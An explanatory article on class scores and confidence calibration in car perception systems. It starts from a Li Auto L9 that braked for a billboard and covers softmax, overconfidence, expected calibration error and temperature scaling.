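# Classification confidence and ambiguous images in driving systems

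## The billboard truck that made a car brake

Most cars that can brake by themselves rely at least partly on a camera and a detector to recognise what lies ahead. A detector is a neural network that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a class, such as "truck" or "pedestrian", and a class score. The class score, which engineers also call confidence, is a number between 0 and 1, so a display might show a score of 0.95 as "truck, 95 percent". Other software then uses the score to decide how much weight to give the box. Roads also contain depictions, which are pictures of objects in print, in paint, in projected light or on a screen. A sharp photograph of a truck has the outline, colours and textures of a truck, so a detector can score it as high as the real vehicle, and a car that acts on the score may brake for an advertisement.

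In 2024, a Li Auto L9, a full-size SUV from a Beijing manufacturer, was doing 77 km/h (48 mph) on China's G70 Expressway when it braked to a stop for vehicles pictured on a billboard, according to Carscoops. The driver behind could not stop in time and ran into the back of it. Two airbags went off and the owner had light injuries to the hands and face, according to the Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 in *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024) (roughly, "Billboard mistaken for real vehicle, emergency braking on expressway leads to rear-end crash").

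The Autopian's article *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* quotes a Li Auto representative as saying that the system "mistakenly identified an advertisement image as a real vehicle". The company promised to improve the software for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car by itself when a collision seems imminent. The owner wanted 20,000 yuan (about $2,750), and Li Auto offered 4,000 yuan.

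The traffic police held the L9's owner fully responsible despite the company's admission, as Wu (2024), in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*, and 海峡都市报 reported. The L9's system counts as driver assistance, and Li Auto's service line told the newspaper that drivers must watch the road, keep their hands on the wheel and take over in an emergency. Chinese law holds the driver responsible for accidents that such a system causes, according to Zhang, in *High end smart driving accidents are frequent*. A year earlier, a Li Auto L7 had also made an emergency stop for a runner pictured on another billboard.

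### Truck or vans, lidar or no lidar

The reports differ on what the billboard showed. Wu describes a truck, Carscoops describes two vans, and a machine translation of Zhang's article describes a minivan. Most of the disagreement seems to come from translation. 海峡都市报 calls the vehicle a Wuling 小货车, literally a "small goods vehicle", which an English-speaking reporter could reasonably translate as either "truck" or "van". An engineer who spoke to the paper identified it as a Wuling Hongguang, which is a small van. The picture therefore most likely showed a small Wuling van, but the accounts don't establish whether there was one vehicle or two, or which class the detector chose.

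The accounts also differ on where the billboard was. Wu puts it at the roadside, The Autopian says the car passed under it, and 海峡都市报 places it high up ahead. An overhead billboard seems more likely, and it makes the error easier to understand, since a panel across the road sits straight ahead in the camera's view.

Whether the car had lidar matters more, because lidar measures distances with laser pulses and should have registered a flat panel above the road. Carscoops describes a lidar mounted just above the windscreen, and CarExpert says the lidar detected two vans stopped on the road.

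The evidence suggests that the car had no lidar. Li Auto's service line identified it as an L9 Pro, a version that finds obstacles with cameras and millimetre-wave radar, and Wu names the same version. Li Auto launched the Pro in August 2023 at 30,000 yuan less than the Max version. It saved the money partly by dropping the lidar and cutting the number of 8-megapixel cameras from six to one, according to TechNode's *Li Auto launches cheaper Pro version of L9 crossover* (2023). Gasgoo's *New Li L9 variant without roof-mounted LiDAR revealed in MIIT’s catalogue* describes a matching official Chinese listing. The Autopian's text says the L9 has a lidar, but one of its picture captions says that lower models omit it.

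The car almost certainly had no lidar. The claim that it was a Pro rests on the company's word, but Carscoops and CarExpert, which both mention a lidar, do not say which version it was.

### From camera image to brake

These systems are usually a chain of camera, detector, tracker, planner and brake. Designs vary by manufacturer, and Li Auto's may differ in its details.

The camera delivers many still images each second. The detector draws boxes on each image and computes a class score for each box, typically by converting raw numbers called logits into scores with a formula such as softmax. At this stage, the output is only a list of rectangles in a flat picture.

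The tracker links the boxes from one image to the next and works out where each object is and how it is moving. It also filters out boxes that appear in only one image, since these are probably glitches. A billboard easily passes this filter because its picture stays in view from one image to the next, and the car approaches it at the same speed as it would approach a parked truck.

The planner is the software that decides what the car should do. Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that detecting an object is not enough reason to brake, since a vehicle parked beside the road may not be a threat, while a much slower one directly ahead may be. One of the main quantities in this decision is time to collision, the time until two objects meet if both keep their current speed and direction. For a stationary object, it is the distance to the object divided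 by the car's speed.

The L9's speed gives a feel for the numbers. At 77 km/h a car covers 21.4 metres a second, so an object 60 metres ahead is 2.8 seconds away. Hard braking on a dry road, at an assumed 8 metres per second squared, takes about 29 metres. That leaves 31 metres, or roughly a second and a half, in which the system can gather more images before it has to commit. (The 60 metres are an illustration; the reports do not give the distance at which the L9 began to brake.)

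The system usually responds in stages. Mihalascu describes a visual or audible warning, sometimes a brief pre-charge of the brakes, and then automatic braking if the driver does not react. The timing depends on the manufacturer's settings, the car's speed, the type of hazard and the sensor confidence. A class score can affect braking through the sensor confidence.

Regulators want automatic emergency braking (AEB) to respond quickly to hazards without braking unnecessarily. The US standard for light vehicles, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), requires AEB to work for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and to avoid a collision in track tests at up to 100 km/h. It also includes two tests for false activation.

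### What camera, radar and lidar measure

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) notes that this captures the colours, shapes and textures of objects. These details make cameras very good at recognising things, but the image does not record distance, so software has to estimate it from cues such as apparent size. A van two metres tall at 50 metres fills the same part of the image as a photograph of a van printed four metres tall at 100 metres. Advertisers have good reason to print things large, and a system that assumes the pictured van is an ordinary size will place it much too close.

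Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. The distance to an object is the speed of light multiplied by the round-trip time, divided by two, so an echo from 60 metres away comes back after 0.4 millionths of a second. Repeating this in many directions gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. These points show the shape of a billboard's surface but not what is printed on it, so CarExpert's version of events is hard to believe even if the car had carried a lidar. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists lidar's drawbacks as cost, large volumes of data and trouble with heavy rain and fog.

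Radar does something similar with radio waves. It measures distance and closing speed well and copes with rain, fog and snow, but Wei and colleagues note that its resolution is too low for detailed classification. A radar typically returns a few scattered points where a lidar would trace an outline. *AD$^2$* (2026) explains that metal reflects radar strongly, while wood is almost transparent to it. A billboard's steel frame could therefore send back a strong echo from the same direction as the pictured truck.

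Height would separate the two, but many automotive radars measure it poorly or not at all. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, still describes radar that measures elevation as an emerging technology. Millimetre-wave radar is also less sensitive to stationary objects, according to an expert who spoke to Wu. Designing it this way makes sense because roads are lined with signs, barriers and bridges, and a car that treated every fixed metal echo as an obstacle would keep braking. The radar on a car like the L9 Pro may therefore have provided only weak evidence against what the camera detected. The public accounts do not include the radar's readings.

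The L9 Pro also has twelve ultrasonic sensors, but these serve mainly for parking and would have been no help at expressway distances.

Most cars combine the output of their sensors. Wei and colleagues distinguish systems that merge raw data, systems that merge features extracted from each sensor's data, and systems that merge each sensor's separate results. Merging helps only to the extent that the sensors measure different things. If a camera supplies the class and a radar supplies a distance for something in the same direction, the combined result can be a truck at 60 metres, even though the camera classified a printed image and the radar measured the distance to a steel frame.

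### Three questions behind one score

On an expressway, a car's detector might draw a box around something ahead and label it "truck" with a class score of 0.95. The object could be a truck blocking the road or an advertisement above the road that shows a truck. The 0.95 is illustrative, since the accounts of the L9 crash give no score for the billboard.

The L9 braked for something that was not an obstacle, an error called false braking. The opposite error, missed braking, is failing to brake for a real obstacle. A manufacturer can always reduce one by accepting more of the other, for instance by raising or lowering the score at which the car reacts, but this does not make the car any better at distinguishing the truck from the advertisement.

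To tell them apart, the system needs answers to three separate questions. Does this patch of the image look like a truck? Is there a solid truck there? Is it in the car's path? The answers come apart in quite ordinary scenes:

| Scene ahead | Looks like a truck? | Solid truck there? | In the car's path? | Should the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck stopped in the lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
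| Truck parked on the hard shoulder | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Truck on an overhead billboard | Yes | No | No | No |
| Overturned truck, underside facing the car | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The class score mainly reflects how closely a patch of the image resembles a given class. The patch in the billboard scene does look like a truck, so a high score there is not a mistake in that sense. In the scene with the overturned truck, the score may be low even though the danger is real.

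Assumptions made after classification can turn a judgment about what an object looks like into a judgment that it is solid and in a particular place. Once the software labels an object "truck", it may assume that the object is the size of a truck and stands on the road. It can then work out a distance and a lane from that size and the point where the object appears to touch the road, even if no sensor has measured the object's position or detected a solid surface.

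The engineer who spoke to 海峡都市报 said that checking how high above the road an object's lowest point appears would rule out some of these false detections, and that a system with several cameras could measure that height. The engineer also called the L9's error rather basic but quite common in driver-assistance systems.

Designers' assumption usually holds because nearly everything that looks like a truck on an ordinary road is a solid truck. It is less reliable where pictures of trucks are common. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of the patches with this score show a truck, real or pictured, that only half of those trucks are solid on this stretch of road, and that nine in ten of the solid ones are in the car's lane. The chance of a solid truck in the car's path is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 43 percent, even though the display would still show "truck, 95 percent".

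## How a network turns an image into a score

A neural network computes the 95 percent on the display from a patch of pixels, the part of the camera image that contains the truck or the picture of one. Scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, the patch is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, each layer slides small grids of weights across its input, multiplies and adds at every position, and typically sets negative results to zero. Early layers detect edges and colours, and later layers combine these into larger patterns such as wheels and windscreens.

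The result is a much shorter list of numbers called features, often a couple of thousand. The network then computes a logit for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a toy network has only three features, and their values for the patch are 2 for "boxy body", 1 for "wheels" and 0 for "row of windows". If the truck weights are 2, 2 and −1, the truck logit is 2×2 + 2×1 − 1×0 = 6. Bus weights of 1, 1 and 3 give a logit of 3, and sign weights of 1, −1 and 0 give a logit of 1. Real features are rarely this easy to name, but the arithmetic is the same. None of these three features measures depth, so a sharp photograph of the truck could produce the same logits as the truck itself.

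### From logits to scores

Softmax turns the logits into scores that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ is its score.

| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 6 | 403.4 | 0.947 |
| Bus | 3 | 20.1 | 0.047 |
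| Sign | 1 | 2.7 | 0.006 |

Rounded to two places, these are the 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 of the billboard example.

The scores depend only on the gaps between the logits. Logits of 1, −2 and −4 have the same gaps as 6, 3 and 1, so they give the same scores. Doubling the logits to 12, 6 and 2 widens the gaps and raises the truck score from 0.947 to 0.997. The order of the classes stays the same, so a network can become more confident this way without classifying any more images correctly. Softmax scores don't necessarily match the true probabilities of the classes, even though they look like probabilities (*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, 2026).

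### What training rewards

The weights come from training on images that people have labelled. For each image, the training program computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. With the scores above, the loss is 0.055 if the label is "truck", 3.055 if it is "bus" and 5.055 if it is "sign". The loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The program adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

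In principle, minimizing the average loss should produce scores that match how often each class occurs. Suppose the network can't distinguish between 100 patches, of which 80 show trucks and 20 show buses. A truck score of 0.95 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.64, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.59. The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the score is 0.8, the true share of trucks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that, in general, the expected loss is lowest only when the scores equal the true class frequencies.

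Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the same point about language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They argue that basic training should not leave easy ways to reduce a model's loss unused. For example, if a model is 70 percent confident on a set of questions but gets only 60 percent right, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss.

These frequencies are those of the population the training images came from, where trucks may be much rarer than on the road ahead.

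### Why large networks become overconfident

In real training sets, nearly every image is unique and has one label, and a large network can fit almost all of them. For an image labeled "truck", the frequency of "truck" among its labels is 100 percent, so the loss keeps falling as the score for "truck" approaches 1. Softmax reaches 1 only if the gap between the logits is infinite.

Training therefore keeps widening the gaps between logits even after the network classifies its training images correctly. Doubling the logits in the example cuts the loss on a real truck from 0.055 to 0.0025. The same change would raise the loss on a bus that the network mistakes for a truck from about 3.1 to 6.0. But if the network no longer makes such mistakes on its training images, nothing in training limits the growth of the logits. The network then becomes more confident in the mistakes it still makes on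 new images.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that when the classes can be separated perfectly, this growth never stops for linear classifiers, which compute their logits directly from the input. The growth is slow, roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The proof doesn't cover deep networks in general, but experiments show similar behavior.

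In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After 150 passes through the training images, the average loss on separate test images began to rise. The increase came entirely from images the network got wrong, while the loss on the others kept falling. The network had become more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

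Developers have a good reason to keep training anyway. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while its test loss was getting worse. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in networks with less weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights, but they did not claim to have shown cause and effect. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) cites Guo and colleagues' figures for one CIFAR-100 network, which had an average confidence of 87 percent but an accuracy of only 72 percent.

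That paper also shows that size can't be the whole explanation. It proves that logistic regression, a simple method with one weight per input, is overconfident too, even when the model has the right form and is trained on far more examples than it has weights. Growing logits don't always worsen calibration either. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) explains that they add to the error when a group of scores is already too high and its accuracy does not improve. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below 1, can even make the network underconfident, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

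Overfitting to the loss is still the best-supported explanation for overconfidence in large image classifiers. Engineers can partly correct this overconfidence after training with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one well-chosen number.

### The closed list of classes

Softmax divides a total of 1 among only the classes on the network's list. A toy network with the classes "truck", "bus" and "sign" has to classify a picture of a truck as one of these three. "Truck" gets most of the total because the picture's colours and outline fit that class best.

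Suppose the designers add a fourth class, "picture of a truck", and train the network on examples of it. If the patch fits this class as well as it fits "truck", both get a logit of 6. Their scores are then about 0.49 each, instead of 0.95 for "truck" alone. The patch has not changed and neither has the truck logit. Much of the original 0.95 reflected the lack of an alternative. (Adding the class helps only if the people who label the training images mark pictures separately from real trucks.)

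Many detectors have a "background" class for everything that is not a listed object. This class helps with sky, asphalt and bushes, but much less with a sharp picture of a truck, because the picture looks far more like a truck than like typical background.

Unfamiliar images can also get high scores for a different reason. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that training enlarges the logits for images unlike the training data as well as for familiar ones. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type that sets negative intermediate results to zero, reach high confidence on inputs far enough from their training data. The proof concerns extreme inputs, such as images with all their pixel values multiplied by a large constant. A billboard showing a truck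 is close to the training data because the network has learned to recognise that sort of truck, so a check for strange-looking images could easily miss it.

### Designs that can report two readings at 0.95

A network can also score each class separately. The sigmoid formula turns a single logit $z$ into a score between 0 and 1 without looking at the other logits:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each score then answers its own yes-or-no question, and the scores don't have to add up to anything in particular. Applied to logits of 6, 3 and 1, the formula gives 0.998, 0.95 and 0.73. (A network trained with sigmoid scores would learn different logits, so these figures only illustrate the formula.)

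The difference between sigmoid and softmax scores matters when a patch fits two descriptions. If "truck" and "billboard" both have a logit of 2.94, their sigmoid scores are 0.95 each, while a softmax over the two classes gives 0.5 each. The sigmoid scores show strong support for both classes, but you can't tell from the softmax scores alone whether the patch fits both well or neither.

| Design | Can "truck" and "billboard" both score 0.95? | Why |
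|---|---|---|
| One softmax that lists both | No | The two scores share a total of 1 |
| One network with sigmoid scores | Yes | Each class has its own yes-or-no score |
| Two networks, each with its own softmax | Yes | Each network has its own total of 1 |
| A camera network and a lidar network | Yes | The totals are separate, and so are the measurements |

As with merged sensors, agreement counts for less when both networks use the same camera image.

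A patch can correctly get high scores for both "looks like a truck" and "part of a billboard", because both can be true. But "solid truck" and "nothing but a picture of a truck" exclude each other. In scenes where a system scores both at 0.95, they can't each be right 95 percent of the time, so at least one score is too high for scenes of that kind.

### What a detector adds

A classifier scores a patch that someone has already cut out. A detector also has to find the patches.

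The network first proposes places where an object might be. Two-stage detectors generate candidate boxes and then classify them. One-stage detectors start from a fixed set of template boxes spread over the image, and query-based detectors start from a fixed number of learned search slots. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) points out that if no proposal covers an object, improving the classifier will not recover it. A car could then fail to brake for an overturned truck in its lane.

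Many detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains any object rather than background. Some multiply it by the class score, so a class score of 0.98 gives a final score of 0.95 when objectness is 0.97, but only 0.49 when objectness is 0.5. The number on the display may be a softmax score, a sigmoid score or a product of two scores, depending on the detector. The network estimates objectness from the same flat image, so the score doesn't measure whether something is solid.

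A single truck usually produces several overlapping boxes. To remove the duplicates, the software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. It measures overlap as the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 80 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 7,200 pixels and cover 8,800, an overlap of 0.82. With a limit of 0.5, the lower-scoring box disappears. (Some query-based detectors learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.)

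This clean-up can discard the second reading of the billboard. If the software compares boxes only within each class, it can keep both a "truck" box and a "billboard" box in the same place. If it compares boxes across classes, it will keep the truck box with a score of 0.95 and discard the billboard box with a score of 0.94.

Finally, the detector drops every box that scores below a reporting threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the truck at 0.95 and discards a box at 0.3, which might be a glitch or a real vehicle in fog. For each remaining box, the planner receives only the winning label and its score, unless the designers send it the full set of scores.

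### Class scores in end-to-end driving models

Many newer systems replace much of this chain with an end-to-end model, a network that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides these models by whether their training includes tasks like mapping and tracking.

A single network that turns images into a driving plan can still contain a form of the class score if it is also trained to detect objects. UniAD, an influential design from 2023, combines detection, tracking, mapping and prediction in one network that outputs a plan. *GGDriver* (2026) lists several successors that still depend on this kind of training. However, the later parts of such a network can use the features behind a detection, so the planned path need not depend on the final label and score, such as "truck, 95 percent".

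Other models have no class score to pass on. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes an open-source model that takes a detailed map, a route, the car's recent motion and images from six cameras. It produces 6.4 seconds of acceleration and curvature values, ten per second, without detection and tracking stages. If the model braked for a billboard, its output would show only a run of negative accelerations. Its developers have not yet shown that it can drive safely when its outputs control the car.

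Some of these models still produce scores, but for paths instead of objects. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch et al., 2026) presents a model that generates candidate paths and rates each one for qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency. It learns from ratings of paths, without labelled three-dimensional boxes. A low safety rating for driving straight on might come from a truck in the lane or from a picture of one, and the rating alone would not show which. The perception part of the system in *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) needs no driving-specific labels because it learns from several existing general-purpose vision models.

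Another group of systems adds language. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), NVIDIA's Alpamayo first writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, then generates acceleration and curvature values. The explanation might mention a stopped truck, but it has no class score attached. It also may not match the real cause of the decision. *AutoE2E* criticizes research on such models for mostly assuming this match without testing it.

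End-to-end training might reduce false braking for pictures. A model that imitates human drivers learns from people who drive past billboards without slowing down, so it can learn to ignore billboards without having a class for them, provided the training data contains enough such scenes. According to the 2025 survey, imitation remains sensitive to distribution shift and to causal confusion, in which a model learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. Only tests with pictures can show how well a particular model handles them.

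Companies differ in how much of the older structure they keep. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). According to notes Merritt posted online, Tesla's engineers can still have the network output objects, signs and road boundaries for inspection, but these outputs are not used to control the car. The notes are a second-hand account and don't specify whether the outputs include anything like a calibrated class score.

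Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the robotaxi company also trains its system end to end, but keeps explicit objects and their attributes alongside the learned features and uses them for safety checks while driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Waymo now probably describes each object with a learned list of numbers rather than attributes chosen by programmers. A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

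*E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版, 2026), a report on a Japanese industry summit, describes how NVIDIA runs two systems side by side, one classical and one based on Alpamayo. Each proposes a path, and a further layer chooses between them. If the classical system includes an ordinary detector, a class score of 0.95 for a billboard could still affect whether the car brakes.

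## How scores are calibrated and checked

A score of 0.95 is useful to the rest of the car only if someone has checked how often the detector is right at that score. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its detector is unsure whether something is in the way. That works only if the detector's scores are low when it is likely to be wrong.

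A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every score $p$, the share of correct answers among all cases with that score is also $p$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the class the network picks, $Y$ is the true class and $\hat{P}$ is the score of the class it picks. A calibrated network should classify about 80 of 100 patches with a score of 0.8 correctly. The probability always refers to some population of images, so a network can be well calibrated for city traffic by day and badly calibrated for country roads at night.

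The formula covers only the winning class. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the highest score was fairly well calibrated in all the detectors it compared, but the remaining scores were not. If a system also uses the runner-up, such as "billboard" behind "truck", that score may be less reliable than the winner's.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

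To check calibration, engineers run the network on labelled images it did not train on. Scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and hardly any two patches share the same one, so the engineers group predictions with similar scores. A reliability diagram plots each group's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. *Can We Trust You?* (2019), an early calibration study of a driving detector, explains that points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many cases are in each group, so a point far from the diagonal may come from just a few images.

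The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are $M$ groups and $n$ cases in total. $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in group $m$, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patches:

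| Group | Patches | Average score | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 100 | 0.55 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Middle scores | 300 | 0.75 | 207 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| High scores | 600 | 0.95 | 528 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.042 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 7.5 percent. The largest gap, 15 percent, is in the smallest group. Guo and colleagues suggest also checking the largest gap in high-risk applications, because the average can hide it.

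The ECE also doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, because it counts only the size of each gap. Errors can cancel out within a group, too. If the network classified the high-score patches correctly 100 percent of the time by day and 90 percent at night, with equal numbers of each, their average accuracy would be 0.95 and the gap would disappear. A network that gave all 1,000 patches a score of 0.775 would have an ECE of zero, because 775 of them are classified correctly, but its scores couldn't be used to separate safe cases from doubtful ones.

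### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct the scores of a network that has finished training. Engineers run the network on a held-out set of labelled images and store the logits. They then divide all the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers try different values of the temperature $T$ and keep the one with the lowest average cross-entropy loss on held-out images. These images have to be new to the network, because minimising the loss on its training images would push the scores towards 1.

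Suppose the toy network from the billboard example gives 100 held-out patches the same logits of 6 for truck, 3 for bus and 1 for sign. Of these patches, 77 show trucks, 17 buses and 6 signs. With $T = 2$ the logits become 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the truck score falls from 0.95 to 0.77.

| T | Truck | Bus | Sign | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
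| 4 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

A temperature of 2 gives the lowest loss of the three, and its scores match the true shares almost exactly. Real patches have many different logits, and the same $T$ has to be used for all of them.

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the winning score and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the ranking of the classes. Guo and colleagues report that finding the best $T$ takes a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware.

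Recalibration can change how the car behaves. If the planner reacts only to scores of at least 0.9, a truck that used to score 0.95 and now scores 0.77 no longer triggers a reaction, so engineers have to choose the threshold again after recalibrating. Recalibration also can't distinguish the real truck from a billboard picture with the same logits, because both now score 0.77.

Temperature scaling needs held-out images from the same population as those the car will encounter. It also applies the same correction to every image, so it can't lower the scores for trucks while raising those for pedestrians.

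### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a second number. It turns a single logit $z$ into the new score $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Here $a$ and $b$ are again the values with the lowest loss on held-out data. For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, a logit of 2.94 gives a score of 0.73 instead of 0.95. The shift $b$ helps when scores are consistently too high or too low. Fitting two numbers doesn't require much data, but they can produce only smooth, S-shaped corrections.

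Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its group in the held-out data, without assuming a particular shape for the relationship between score and accuracy. In the table of 1,000 patches, every score in the top group becomes 0.88, which removes the difference between a patch at 0.91 and one at 0.99. The method needs enough cases in every group to estimate accuracy, and it can change which class has the highest score.

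Isotonic regression fits a step function to the data that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose four neighbouring groups of 100 boxes, in order of rising score, have accuracies of 0.60, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into one step at 0.725. This can correct irregular errors, but with little data the steps follow chance variations.

All of these methods assume the labels are correct, which is doubtful where people disagree about them. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on each of two experts' labels and averaged the models' scores. This gave a calibration error of 8 percent, compared with 15 percent for models trained on a mixture of the labels.

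### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

Guo and colleagues' paper is the usual starting point for modern work on calibration. A study from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues showed that this no longer held for the larger networks of 2017, and compared several corrections on six sets of images and four sets of documents. Most networks had an ECE between 4 and 10 percent before correction. Some of the results for images, in percent:

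| Network and images | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 5-layer LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 50-layer ResNet, car models | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Temperature scaling gave the lowest calibration error in ten of the fifteen image tests. This surprised Guo and colleagues because more flexible methods should do at least as well. One of these, matrix scaling, recombines all the logits using a full grid of weights. It raised the calibration error of the 110-layer ResNet to 25.5 percent because it had to fit about 10,000 weights to 5,000 held-out images.

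Isotonic regression probably also performed poorly because there was too little data. Guo and colleagues fitted a separate step function for each class, and with 100 classes there were only about 50 held-out images of each.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

Other methods are meant to prevent overconfidence during training. With label smoothing, the targets for an image of a truck might be 0.9 for "truck" and 0.05 each for "bus" and "sign", instead of 1, 0 and 0. The loss is then lowest when the truck logit is about 2.9 above the others, so widening the gap further no longer reduces it. But someone has to choose the 0.9 before knowing how accurate the trained network will be. If the network is right 99 percent of the time on clear pictures of trucks, scores near 0.9 are too low for those pictures.

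Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the score for the correct class, $p$, rises:

$$\text{loss} = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p$$

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed focal loss to counter the overfitting they had observed. With $\gamma = 2$, an image scored at 0.95 counts for only 0.0025 times its usual loss, so raising the score further barely reduces the loss.

A drawback of focal loss is that it is not lowest when the score equals the true frequency. For the 100 indistinguishable patches of which 80 show trucks, focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at a truck score of about 0.63 instead of 0.80. This pull towards lower scores can offset overconfidence, but if it is too strong, the network becomes underconfident. Both label smoothing and focal loss require retraining the network, while the corrections after training work on any finished network.

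### Newer networks

Later studies found that large networks are not always overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared many image classifiers in 2021 and found no general trend towards worse calibration in more recent or more accurate ones. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, two designs that don't use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the differences, so design seemed to matter too. The newest designs were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, according to a passage from the study quoted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

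In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three older and three newer networks on ImageNet and found that the newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percent. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but had a lower ECE of 3.8 percent. Temperature scaling, a simple adjustment, removed most of ConvNeXt's error, reducing its ECE to 1.6 percent, and reduced the Vision Transformer's to 2.1 percent.

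Distribution shift generally makes networks more confident relative to their accuracy. In the older networks this added to the calibration error, and their ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points on a newly collected version of ImageNet. In the newer networks it offset their underconfidence, and their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points. This offset partly explains why the newer networks were better calibrated under shift.

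Recalibration can remove this protection. When Hekler and colleagues applied temperature scaling to EVA using normal images and then tested it on heavily corrupted ones, its ECE was 1.8 to 3.4 points higher than without the scaling. They also found that the patterns from ImageNet did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of age. A manufacturer therefore can't infer the size or even the direction of the error from the type of network, and has to measure it on road images.

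### Why detectors are harder to check

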